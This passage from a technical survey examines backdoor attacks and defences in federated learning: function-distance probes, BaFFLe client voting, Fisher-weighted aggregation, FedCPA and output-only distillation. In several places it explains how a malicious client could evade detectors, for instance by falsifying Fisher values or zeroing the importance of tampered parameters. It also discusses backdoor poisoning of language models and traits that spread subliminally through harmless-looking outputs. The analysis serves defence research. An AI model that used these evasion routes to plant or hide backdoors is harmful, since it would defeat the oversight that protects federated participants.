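That condition still appears to hold, though nobody has proved it. Digital signatures depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Mathematicians do not know for certain that any exist, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify 'Master Problem' Underlying All Cryptography* (2022). In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, the basis of some newer signature schemes. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), it is slower than existing attacks at the key sizes in use. NPR's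 *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, says that a US advisory discusses a threat to "certain forms of cryptographic systems currently in use", but does not name them. Some schemes may therefore fail, but the theorem requires only one secure scheme.

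The theorem is about testing a model from outside. A federated server can also read the parameters, and for one common kind of backdoor this helps in principle. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of their training examples. The attackers' training procedure turns a set of labelled examples into a model that recognises the trigger. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally good recogniser. If the backdoor responds to 95% of triggered inputs and 2% of clean ones, the defender's recogniser will be wrong on at most 5% of inputs.

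Kaneko's experiments with language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this argument. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together as they used more examples. Neither could learn the trigger when it depended on a much harder secret rule.

This is of limited use to a federated server, which needs examples that carry the trigger and usually has none until someone discovers the attack. A malicious client can also set parameters directly instead of training on labels, and Kaneko's proof does not cover that case.

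### Honest clients that should behave differently

Function distance can also make a useful client look harmful. Suppose ten clients send models to a server whose probe set has 1,000 pictures, including ten kangaroos and ten green cars. Nine models label the kangaroos as dogs. The tenth client has its own photographs of kangaroos, and its model classifies the ten in the probe set correctly. If its answers are otherwise the same and all the models are fully confident, its function distance from each of the others is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 2}$, or about 0.14. A backdoored model that differs from those nine only by labeling the ten green cars as birds is the same distance from them.

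No distance threshold can accept one and reject the other. The distance from model A to model B is the same as the distance from B to A, so it doesn't show which model is right. Going with the majority doesn't help either, since nine of the ten clients are wrong about kangaroos. The server needs correct labels for the pictures the models disagree on, and those are likely to be the rare pictures for which it has the fewest labels.

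If the probe set contained no kangaroos, the tenth client would look normal and the server would accept its update. But the server would also accept an update from a client trained to label kangaroos as cars.

### Similar representations, different outputs

Some detectors compare hidden layers, on the assumption that models with similar representations do similar things. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that either kind of similarity can occur without the other. They study a network with two layers of weights and no ReLU,

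$$h = W_1x, \qquad y = W_2h ,$$

where $h$ is the representation of input $x$. This network is simple enough for them to describe every set of weights that solves a given task as well as possible.

The final weights $W_2$ do not affect $h$, so an attacker can change a classifier's answers without changing any representation, as in the earlier example of swapping the output weights for "cat" and "dog".

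Models with identical outputs can also have very different representations. Suppose a layer with two units represents two pictures as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding a third unit with an outgoing weight of zero doesn't change the output. But if that unit's activation is 5 for the first picture and 0 for the second, the distance between the two representations rises from 1.41 to 5.20. A detector that compared these distances could reject an honest client because of the added unit.

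Braun and colleagues took a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units that classified MNIST digits and changed its activations on 1,024 images until the table of activations looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

Representations are more reliable evidence when the weights are as small as the task allows. In the two-layer network, Braun and colleagues prove that all solutions with the smallest possible weights place the inputs at the same distances from each other. A similar result holds for the networks that best withstand random noise in their parameters. The earlier one-unit network shows why noise matters. The parameters (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) give the same function, but if small random noise of variance $s^2$ disturbs both parameters, the expected squared error at $x = 1$ is about

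$$s^2(a^2 + b^2),$$

which is $2s^2$ for the first pair and $16s^2$ for the second. Noise therefore favours the balanced pair, which is also the one with the smallest weights.

The digit network started from small random weights, and ordinary training gave it representations that reflected the classes before Braun and colleagues altered it. Honest clients that train in a similar way may therefore have comparable representations. But a malicious client does not have to train that way, and even where the task determines the hidden layer, it can still change the final layer.

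### When the server cannot see individual models

All these comparisons require access to each client's model, which secure aggregation prevents. In a simple version, two clients agree on a secret random number, say 100. One adds it to its update of 3, and the other subtracts it from its update of 5. The server receives 103 and −95, which add up to the correct total of 8 but conceal the separate updates. Dropping this protection to look for attackers puts clients' privacy at risk, because an update can reveal information about the data used to compute it.

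Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, avoid the conflict by testing only the combined model, and by having clients do it with their own data:

1. After each round, the server sends the new global model and a series of recently accepted ones to ten randomly chosen clients.
2. Each client runs these models on its own labelled examples. For every class, it records how many examples each model misses and how many it wrongly assigns to that class.
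3. The client checks whether the latest change in these error rates is unusual compared with the changes between earlier models. If so, it votes to reject the new model.
4. If at least $q$ clients vote against the model, the server discards it and returns to the previous one.

This method also relies on side effects, so no client needs an example of the trigger. For instance, if the share of cars that a model misclassifies normally changes by less than half a percentage point per round, a client with enough pictures of cars will notice a sudden rise of four points. The clients also have more varied data than a server could easily collect, and an attacker cannot see it.

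Some of the voters may be malicious, and some honest ones may have no pictures of cars. Suppose that among $n$ voters, $m$ are malicious and $h$ are honest but mistaken. For the correct votes to decide the outcome, the threshold must satisfy

$$m + h < q \le n - m - h .$$

With ten voters, two of them malicious and two mistaken, $q$ can be 5 or 6. With three malicious voters and two mistaken ones, no threshold works. Non-IID data therefore reduces the number of attackers the vote can tolerate.

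Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on handwritten characters with 3,550. In each attack, a single client tried to replace the global model with a backdoored one. On CIFAR-10, with $q = 5$ and a history of 20 changes between models, the voting clients caught every attack and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of the clean models. When a server ran the same check alone on its own data, it also caught every attack but wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of the clean models.

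The perfect detection rate is uncertain because each setting had at most 15 attacks. By the formula at the start of this section, a method that misses 18% of attacks would still catch 15 in a row about 5% of the time. Detection also depended heavily on the length of the history. With a history of ten changes, BaFFLe missed every attack on the handwriting data, and with 30, the clients missed 60% of the attacks in one of the CIFAR-10 settings.

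BaFFLe did much worse when Zhang and colleagues tested it with 40% of the clients malicious and attacks in every round: on average, the backdoor still worked more than 45% of the time. These conditions were harder than those BaFFLe was designed for. On the image datasets, their runs lasted only 20 rounds, whereas Andreina and colleagues' main tests started from a model already trained for 10,000 clean rounds. Zhang and colleagues also used a history of ten, the setting that had failed on handwriting. Their result shows that BaFFLe defends poorly against many attackers early in training, but it does not contradict the better results on mature models.

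Persistent attackers can make the server discard honest updates even when the vote works perfectly, because BaFFLe can detect a bad round but cannot identify the client responsible. If 10% of a large population is malicious and ten clients take part per round, about 65% of rounds will include at least one attacker. BaFFLe also cannot determine whether an unusual change in error rates is good or bad. If the kangaroo client taught the global model to recognise kangaroos, the error rate for that class would fall abruptly, and clients with a few kangaroo pictures might vote to reject the improvement.

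Validation also moves load from the server to the clients. With a history of 20, each voter receives 22 models. The ResNet-18 classifiers in these tests have about 11 million parameters, so at four bytes per parameter, each voter downloads nearly a gigabyte. A hospital could easily handle this, but it is a lot for a phone.

### Probes without suitable data

A server that has access to individual models but no suitable data can generate its own test inputs. FedMID's results with random noise and Pan and Tang's results with secret artificial inputs are the main evidence that this can work.

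Noise has an advantage over real pictures because it includes combinations of pixels that they never contain. In another experiment with ReLU digit classifiers, Braun and colleagues changed the weights only in ways that didn't affect the network's output on the training images, such as altering the weight of a pixel that is always black. The altered networks had the same test error as the originals without noise, but made more errors than the originals when noise was added to the test images. Noise images would also expose the backdoor attached to the corner pixel above, because they would make that pixel bright.

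Random noise is unlikely to reproduce a large backdoor trigger. Suppose every pixel of a noise image is black or white with equal probability. A white square of 3 by 3 pixels appears in a given corner once in 512 images on average, so a test with 500 images has a 38% chance of missing it. A square of 5 by 5 pixels appears there about once in 34 million images. Noise is more likely to activate a backdoor that also responds to part of its trigger, and less likely to activate one that responds only when the rest of the picture looks normal.

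A defender can search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to turn up by chance. Trigger inversion does this by adjusting an input step by step until the model behaves in the suspected way. Kaneko found that, for one family of triggers, examples labelled by an existing inversion method were good enough to reconstruct rules of up to moderate complexity. Beyond that, the more complex the rule, the more additional examples it needed compared with using exact labels. In a federation, the server would have to repeat the search for every suspicious client or search only the global model.

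### Combining several tests

A server can use several tests that fail in different circumstances, but the benefit depends on how it combines them. Suppose a parameter test misses 30% of harmful updates and flags 10% of honest ones, while a function test misses 10% and flags 5%, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmful updates missed | Honest updates flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter test only | 30% | 10% |
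| Function test only | 10% | 5% |
| Flag an update if either test does | 3% | 14.5% |
| Flag an update only if both tests do | 37% | 0.5% |

Flagging an update only if it fails both tests saves computation, because the server needs to run only the models that the less demanding parameter test has flagged. But an attacker who passes the parameter test never faces the function test. Flagging an update if it fails either test is much safer against attackers, but it excludes more honest clients, often those with unusual data. Such clients may well fail both tests, so the tests' errors are unlikely to be independent.

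In *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose CustodianFL, a two-stage detector that can avoid removing honest clients in rounds without an attack. The server first computes the cosine similarity of each client's model to the previous global model and to the client's own earlier model. Only if one of these similarities is low does it look for attackers, by measuring each model's Euclidean distance from the previous global model and removing models whose distance is more than $\lambda$ standard deviations above the mean.

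The second stage works poorly in small federations because an outlier also increases the standard deviation. Among $n$ clients, no client's distance can exceed the mean by more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. For ten clients this limit is 2.85, so with $\lambda = 3$ the server could never remove anyone. With $\lambda = 2$ it could remove one extreme attacker, but two attackers at the same distance would each be at most 1.90 standard deviations above the mean, so both would stay. Both stages use parameters, so a harmful update of ordinary length and direction could pass them both.

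Tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a more varied combination could help. One rival method they tested was a parameter-based detector that learns what normal updates look like. With 40% of the clients malicious, it reduced attack success to 0.3% or less on two simple image datasets, but attack success on news articles still averaged 85.8%. In separate detection tests, BaFFLe, which checks predictions, was more accurate on text than on images. Zhang and colleagues explain that the text backdoor changed the models' ordinary errors more visibly. They did not test the two methods together.

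BaFFLe provides more direct evidence for combining tests, although its server and clients apply the same test to different data. Andreina and colleagues had attackers prepare poisoned models that passed the check on the attackers' own examples. The server alone missed a third of these attacks in two of the three ways of dividing the data, and the clients alone missed 11% in one of the three. Voting together, they missed none. But adding tests does not always help. On coloured digits, Federated Behavioural Shields did worse with errors and counterfactuals together than with counterfactuals alone.

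## Weighting parameter changes by their effect on outputs

A server can also keep comparing parameters but give more weight to those that affect the outputs most. The Jacobian argument above gives such a measure for squared differences in outputs. For models that output probabilities, the usual starting point is KL divergence.

### From KL divergence to Fisher information

Suppose training changes a model's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta + d$, and write $\mathrm{KL}(d)$ for the KL divergence between its old and new outputs.

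Dhawan, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Function Space Aggregation for Federated Learning at Scale*, expand this in powers of $d$. The constant term is zero because the models are identical when $d = 0$. The linear term is zero as well, because KL divergence is never negative, so $d = 0$ is its lowest point and the slope there is zero. To second order, that leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(d) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top F d, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\nabla \log p(y \mid x;\theta)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid x;\theta)^\top\big],$$

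where $F$ is the Fisher information and $p(y \mid x;\theta)$ is the probability the original model gives to class $y$ for input $x$. For a network with 200,000 parameters, $F$ has 40 billion entries, so in practice researchers usually keep only the diagonal, which has one weight per parameter:

$$\mathrm{KL}(d) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k F_{kk}\, d_k^2 .$$

For example, suppose a model chooses between two classes using the score $20\theta_1 + 0.2\theta_2$, and both parameters start at 0, so each class has probability 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is (10, 0.1) for one class and (−10, −0.1) for the other. Squaring the entries of either gradient gives a diagonal of (100, 0.01).

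| Update | Length | Diagonal estimate | True KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.434 |
| (0, 5) | 5 | 0.125 | 0.120 |

The second update is 50 times longer but changes the outputs about a quarter as much. A norm limit of 1 would shorten the second update and leave the first unchanged.

The average over $y$ uses the model's own predictions, so computing $F$ requires inputs but not correct labels. A server with a probe set could compute the diagonal of $F$ once per round for the global model, then score every update without running any client's model. This method still requires suitable inputs, as direct tests do.

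Many systems use the real labels instead, which gives the "empirical" Fisher information. Dhawan, Huang and colleagues warn in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (2023) that this version has a weaker theoretical basis and can behave differently. If a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on every example, the empirical Fisher information is too small by a factor of 99.

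### How FedFish combines updates

FedFish, the method of Dhawan, Mitchell and colleagues, uses the diagonal to merge client models:

1. The server sends out the global model, and each client trains it on its own data.
2. Each client goes through its data once more without changing the model. For every parameter it adds up the squared gradients, which gives an estimate of its Fisher diagonal.
3. The client sends both its update and this list, so it uploads twice as many numbers as in federated averaging.
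4. For each parameter $k$, the server computes a weighted average of the clients' changes,

$$\bar\Delta_k = \frac{\sum_i n_i F_{i,k}\,\Delta_{i,k}}{\sum_i n_i F_{i,k}},$$

where $F_{i,k}$ is the Fisher value that client $i$ reports for that parameter.

5. The server uses the result for one step of its own optimiser, which produces the next global model.

The average in step 4 minimises the total approximate KL divergence from the clients' models, with each client's outputs measured on that client's data. Suppose two clients with equally large datasets change a parameter by 1 and by 3, and report Fisher values of 9 and 1. Plain averaging changes the parameter by 2, with a total approximate divergence of 5, while FedFish changes it by 1.2, with a total of 1.8. If all clients reported the same Fisher values, FedFish would reduce to plain averaging.

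The table compares the two methods after equal numbers of rounds. EMNIST contains handwritten characters divided by writer, Stack Overflow contains forum posts divided by user, and C4 is a large collection of web pages divided by site. The figures are the percentage of images classified correctly for EMNIST and of next tokens predicted correctly for the other two.

| Training data | Tested on | Local epochs | Plain average | FedFish |
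|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | EMNIST | 4 | 81.4 | 82.6 |
| EMNIST | EMNIST | 16 | 77.5 | 82.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 4 | 35.8 | 36.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 16 | 33.3 | 37.7 |
| Stack Overflow | Stack Overflow | 8 | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| Stack Overflow | Stack Overflow | 16 | 21.8 | 31.3 |
| C4 | Stack Overflow | 16 | 18.8 | 19.5 |
| C4 | Stack Overflow, after fine-tuning on 25% of each user's posts | 16 | 19.6 | 26.9 |
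| C4 | Stack Overflow, after fine-tuning on 50% of each user's posts | 16 | 23.0 | 27.8 |

When training and testing used the same dataset, FedFish helped most when clients trained for a long time between rounds, which is when their models drift furthest apart. The paper's headline gain of 5 to 7%, which is in percentage points, comes from the last two rows and depends on fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, FedFish was less than a point ahead, and halfway through training it was slightly behind.

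It is less clear why FedFish works. If it preserves the clients' behaviour better than plain averaging does, its merged models should lose less accuracy on each client's data. Dhawan and colleagues measured this drop and found it smaller with FedFish throughout training on CIFAR-100. On C4, however, the drop was smaller with plain averaging in the last fifth of the rounds, although FedFish still ended with the better model.

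One version of FedFish needs less computation because it skips the extra pass over the data and reuses gradients from the last local epoch, when the model is still changing. Dhawan and colleagues trained and tested it on C4 with 16 local epochs. Without fine-tuning, this cruder estimate lowered accuracy from 32.4% to 30.3%, below the 31.0% of plain averaging. After fine-tuning on half of each client's data, it raised accuracy from 34.0% to 44.3%, so a more faithful approximation to function distance evidently doesn't always produce a better model.

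FedFish combines updates without checking for bad ones. It also gives an attacker a new way to gain influence, because the server cannot check a client's Fisher values without that client's data. Suppose nine honest clients report a value of 1 for some parameter and a malicious one reports 1,000. If their datasets are the same size, the malicious client gets 99% of the weight for that parameter, compared with 10% under plain averaging. Limiting the length of updates would not fix this, because the false weight still multiplies whatever change the limit allows. The server could require each client's Fisher values to add up to the same total, but an attacker could still concentrate its total on the few parameters it wants to control.

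### Interactions that the diagonal misses

Even when clients report their Fisher values honestly, the approximation can be far off, because it holds only for small changes. In the two-class example, the approximation gives a KL divergence of 12.5 for an update of (0, 50), but the true value is 4.3.

The diagonal also ignores interactions between parameters. The update (0.1, −10) changes the score by 2 − 2 = 0, so the outputs stay the same. The update (0.1, 10) changes the score by 4, and the true divergence is 1.33. The diagonal estimate is 1 for both. The full matrix has an off-diagonal entry of 1, which changes the estimates to 0 and 2, respectively.

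This may partly explain why a Fisher-weighted distance predicted forgetting much less accurately than KL divergence did in the experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues.

Dhawan, Huang and colleagues developed an estimate that allows for interactions between layers. For each input, they note which ReLU units are on in the original model. They then send the input through the changed weights, but keep the same units on and the same units off. The earlier network $f(x) = a\max(0, bx)$ shows what this gains:

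| Move from (1, 1) to | Jacobian estimate | With units held fixed | True function distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1.15 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| (1, −1) | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.58 |

The new estimate is exact in the first two rows because it multiplies the actual new weights. Both estimates fail in the last row, where the change switches the unit off.

To avoid storing any training examples, the practical version keeps only how often each unit is on and the mean and covariance of the inputs. It treats the units as switching on and off independently at random. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the covariance alone has 9.4 million entries, but on MNIST, keeping only the variances lowered accuracy by at most about a percentage point.

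Dhawan and colleagues tested the estimate on networks that learned several tasks in turn, using it to penalise changes to the outputs on old tasks. When the tasks were different groups of digits, average accuracy was 99.7% with this penalty and 63.1% with elastic weight consolidation, which uses a Fisher diagonal. When the tasks differed in how the pixels were shuffled, the averages were 96.0% and 84.0%.

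The results of Dhawan and colleagues suggest that ignoring interactions between parameters, as the diagonal approximation does, weakens such older methods more than the second-order approximation, which the researchers mainly blame. A version that kept these interactions and applied the second-order approximation to stored examples reached 99.5% and 96.5% on the same two tests. The new estimate was still closer to the true function distance in direct comparisons, and its advantage in ranking networks by that distance grew with the number of layers.

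None of these tests involved a federation, where someone would have to supply the summaries of the inputs and units. A dishonest client could falsify any summaries it supplied, and summaries the server computed from its own probe set would describe only the inputs in that set.

### Detectors that use parameter importance

Some detectors collect Fisher values from clients. *Parameter Disparities Dissection for Backdoor Defense in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Huang, Ye and colleagues) describes a method in which each client computes a Fisher diagonal on its own data and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The server multiplies each client's changes by these importance values and measures how far the result lies from the weighted average. It then groups the clients by this distance and excludes the more distant group. The idea is that a client with a backdoor relies on different parameters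 from an honest client, even one with unusual data.

A malicious client could report an importance of 0 for every parameter it has tampered with, which would remove those changes from the distance. The changes would still reach the global model, because when the server combines the remaining updates, it leaves changes with an importance of 0 at their original size and enlarges important ones by up to 46%.

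A related method, from *Fisher Calibration for Backdoor-Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning* by Huang, Ye and colleagues, gives the server a partial check. The server computes a second Fisher diagonal for each client's model on clean validation data, and reduces the client's weight if it differs greatly from the client's own diagonal. An attacker could get around this by computing its diagonal on clean examples. The reduction is also mild, because the weights come from a logistic function that leaves the most suspicious client with about 54% as much weight as the least suspicious one.

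In the second method, clients also penalise changes to parameters whose importance differs between the two lists. In a test of this penalty on CIFAR-10, the backdoor failed 70.1% of the time and the model's accuracy was 58.7%. When importance was measured by the size of the gradients instead of their squares, the backdoor failed 92.7% of the time, but accuracy was only 24.0%. The backdoor may have failed more often because the model had learned so little.

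FedCPA, one of the rivals in the FedMID tests, avoids self-reported values. Han, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis*, have the server compute the importance of each parameter as

$$|\Delta_{i,k}\,\theta_{i,k}| ,$$

the size of the change times the size of the resulting parameter. For each client, the server lists the 1% of parameters with the highest importance and the 1% with the lowest. It scores two clients as similar if their lists overlap and rank the shared parameters in a similar order. A client's normality score is its average similarity to the other clients plus its similarity to an earlier global model. The server then converts the scores to weights with the same formula as FedMID.

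This importance does not estimate a change's effect on outputs. For the network $f(x) = a\max(0,bx)$ at (100, 0.01), raising $b$ by 0.141 had about 10,000 times the effect of raising $a$ by the same amount. FedCPA would rank the two changes in the wrong order, giving the first an importance of 0.02 and the second 14.1. FedCPA relies instead on the observation that the most and least important parameters tended to keep their ranks in honest training, while poisoning changed those ranks more.

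The least important parameters were especially informative. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 12.5% of the time with the full method, 18.9% without the lists of most important parameters, and 36.8% without the lists of least important ones. Han and colleagues suggest that poisoning uses parameters that honest training does not.

Fisher weighting would tend to hide such changes. In the earlier example, the backdoor is attached to a corner pixel that is black in every ordinary picture, so the weight for that pixel has a Fisher value of exactly zero on those pictures. A Fisher-weighted distance would therefore ignore any change to that weight. FedCPA could detect the change, because the weight would be among the least important for honest clients but not for the attacker.

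The table shows FedCPA's results against backdoors as attack success followed by accuracy on ordinary images, both in percent. The first column gives the share of poisoned examples in the attackers' training data.

| Poisoned share | Dataset | Plain average | Multi-Krum | FedCPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | CIFAR-10 | 71.0 / 72.1 | 63.8 / 69.9 | 21.9 / 68.8 |
| 80% | CIFAR-10 | 50.9 / 69.3 | 40.4 / 69.0 | 12.5 / 72.3 |
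| 50% | Tiny-ImageNet | 96.6 / 39.5 | 74.6 / 37.1 | 43.2 / 30.1 |
| 80% | Tiny-ImageNet | 96.1 / 38.8 | 19.0 / 36.3 | 4.8 / 38.7 |

Attackers who poisoned a smaller share of their data were more successful against all three rules. Zhang and colleagues argued that such attackers would barely affect the global model. This result counts against their argument, although it concerned much smaller shares. On Tiny-ImageNet with the smaller share, FedCPA also lowered ordinary accuracy by 9 points, and the backdoor still worked 43% of the time.

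The later FedMID paper reports an attack success rate of 18.5% for FedCPA on CIFAR-10, although its figures for plain averaging and Multi-Krum match those in the 80% row. At the original 12.5%, FedCPA would be almost level with FedMID's 11.8%. The advantage of comparing representations on that dataset may therefore be smaller than the FedMID paper's figures suggest.

FedCPA's performance depends heavily on the length of its lists. When the lists held 2% of the parameters instead of 1%, attack success was 15.6%. It was 63.4% with 0.5% and 51.6% with 5%, both higher than with no defence. The server's operator can't tune this setting by measuring attack success, because the operator doesn't know the trigger.

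### Exchanging outputs instead of parameters

If outputs are what matters, clients could send those instead of their parameters. In consensus distillation, a decentralised method by Taya and colleagues, devices first agree on a set of public inputs, which need no labels. Each device trains on its own data, runs its model on the public inputs and sends the outputs to its neighbours. It then trains its model to bring its outputs closer to the neighbours' average. This directly reduces the function distance between models, though their parameters can stay far apart.

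Taya and colleagues compared this with parameter averaging among ten devices, each with examples from only a fifth of the classes. The table gives each method's best average accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Neighbours per device | Averaging parameters | Exchanging outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 51.9 | 69.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 82.1 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 40.2 | 60.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 66.2 | 63.3 |
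| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 7.0 | 20.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 6.9 | 25.8 |

Exchanging outputs helped most when devices had few neighbours. It also usually reduces communication, because the amount of data depends on the number of public inputs, not on the size of the model. For 10,000 inputs and ten classes, a device sends 400 kilobytes, compared with 6.7 megabytes for the parameters of the main network. The parameters of a much smaller network in the same study took only 202 kilobytes.

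*Distributed Subliminal Learning* (Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues, October 2026) removes the need for public data. Each client runs its model on random inputs and sends the server only the outputs. The server can regenerate the inputs from a shared random seed, and it trains the global model to reproduce the outputs.

It may seem odd that this works, since random inputs have nothing to do with the clients' tasks. But the clients all start from the same model, so a change in their outputs on any inputs carries information about how their parameters moved. Let $H$ be the Fisher information of the global model on the random inputs, and $a_i$ the weight of client $i$. For small updates, the server approximately minimises

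$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i\,(\delta - \Delta_i)^\top H\,(\delta - \Delta_i)$$

over its own change $\delta$. FedFish minimises a similar sum, but with a different matrix for each client. Here $H$ is the same for all, so the plain weighted average of the updates is a solution. The server can recover that average only in directions that affect the outputs on the random inputs. If $H$ were diagonal with entries 100 and 0, it would learn how the clients had changed the first parameter and nothing about the second.

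With 20 clients, the method reached 96.8% accuracy on MNIST, half a percentage point below federated averaging, and clients uploaded 8.9 times less data in total. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 9.9 points below federated averaging, and clients uploaded 136 times less data. Using more random inputs and choosing them better raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 56.3% to 63.0%, but clients then uploaded 7 times less data than with federated averaging, rather than 136 times less.

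Fenoglio and colleagues also combined language models this way. Ten participants fine-tuned copies of a small model on school mathematics problems, then had their copies continue lists of random numbers. A fresh copy trained only on these continuations solved 32.2% of new problems, up from 10.2% before training. The participants' own models averaged 58.9%. Averaging the participants' low-rank adapters gave only 10.8%, but this baseline averages each adapter's two factors separately. Different pairs of factors can represent the same update, which may explain some of the baseline's failure.

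A server that receives only outputs can't compute parameter distances or run a suspicious model on new inputs. It also can't verify that the outputs came from a model, since a malicious client can make them up. But nothing else from the client reaches the global model, so the server can examine everything it is about to train on. If clients send parameters instead, a model can behave well on the server's probe set and badly on other inputs.

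If all clients use the same inputs, the server can calculate the function distance between any two clients directly from what they sent. In the main experiments of Fenoglio and colleagues, each client used its own random inputs, so the server could compare a client's outputs only with those of a model it held itself, such as the global model.

How much one client can influence the average also depends on the form of the outputs. If ten clients send probabilities for the same input and the server averages them, one client can shift the average for any class by at most 0.1. Logits are unbounded, so one client can shift their average by any amount. If nine clients send a logit of 2 and the tenth sends 1,000, the average is 101.8.

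Examining the outputs may still not reveal what a model will learn from them. In another experiment, Fenoglio and colleagues trained three language models to name the cat, pasta and the maple as their favourite animal, food and tree. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the three models' continuations of random numbers. The copy picked up all three preferences, naming the favourite about 95 percentage points more often than the original. A backdoor might spread the same way, through outputs that look harmless. Fenoglio and colleagues did not test malicious participants, and most of their experiments used IID data.
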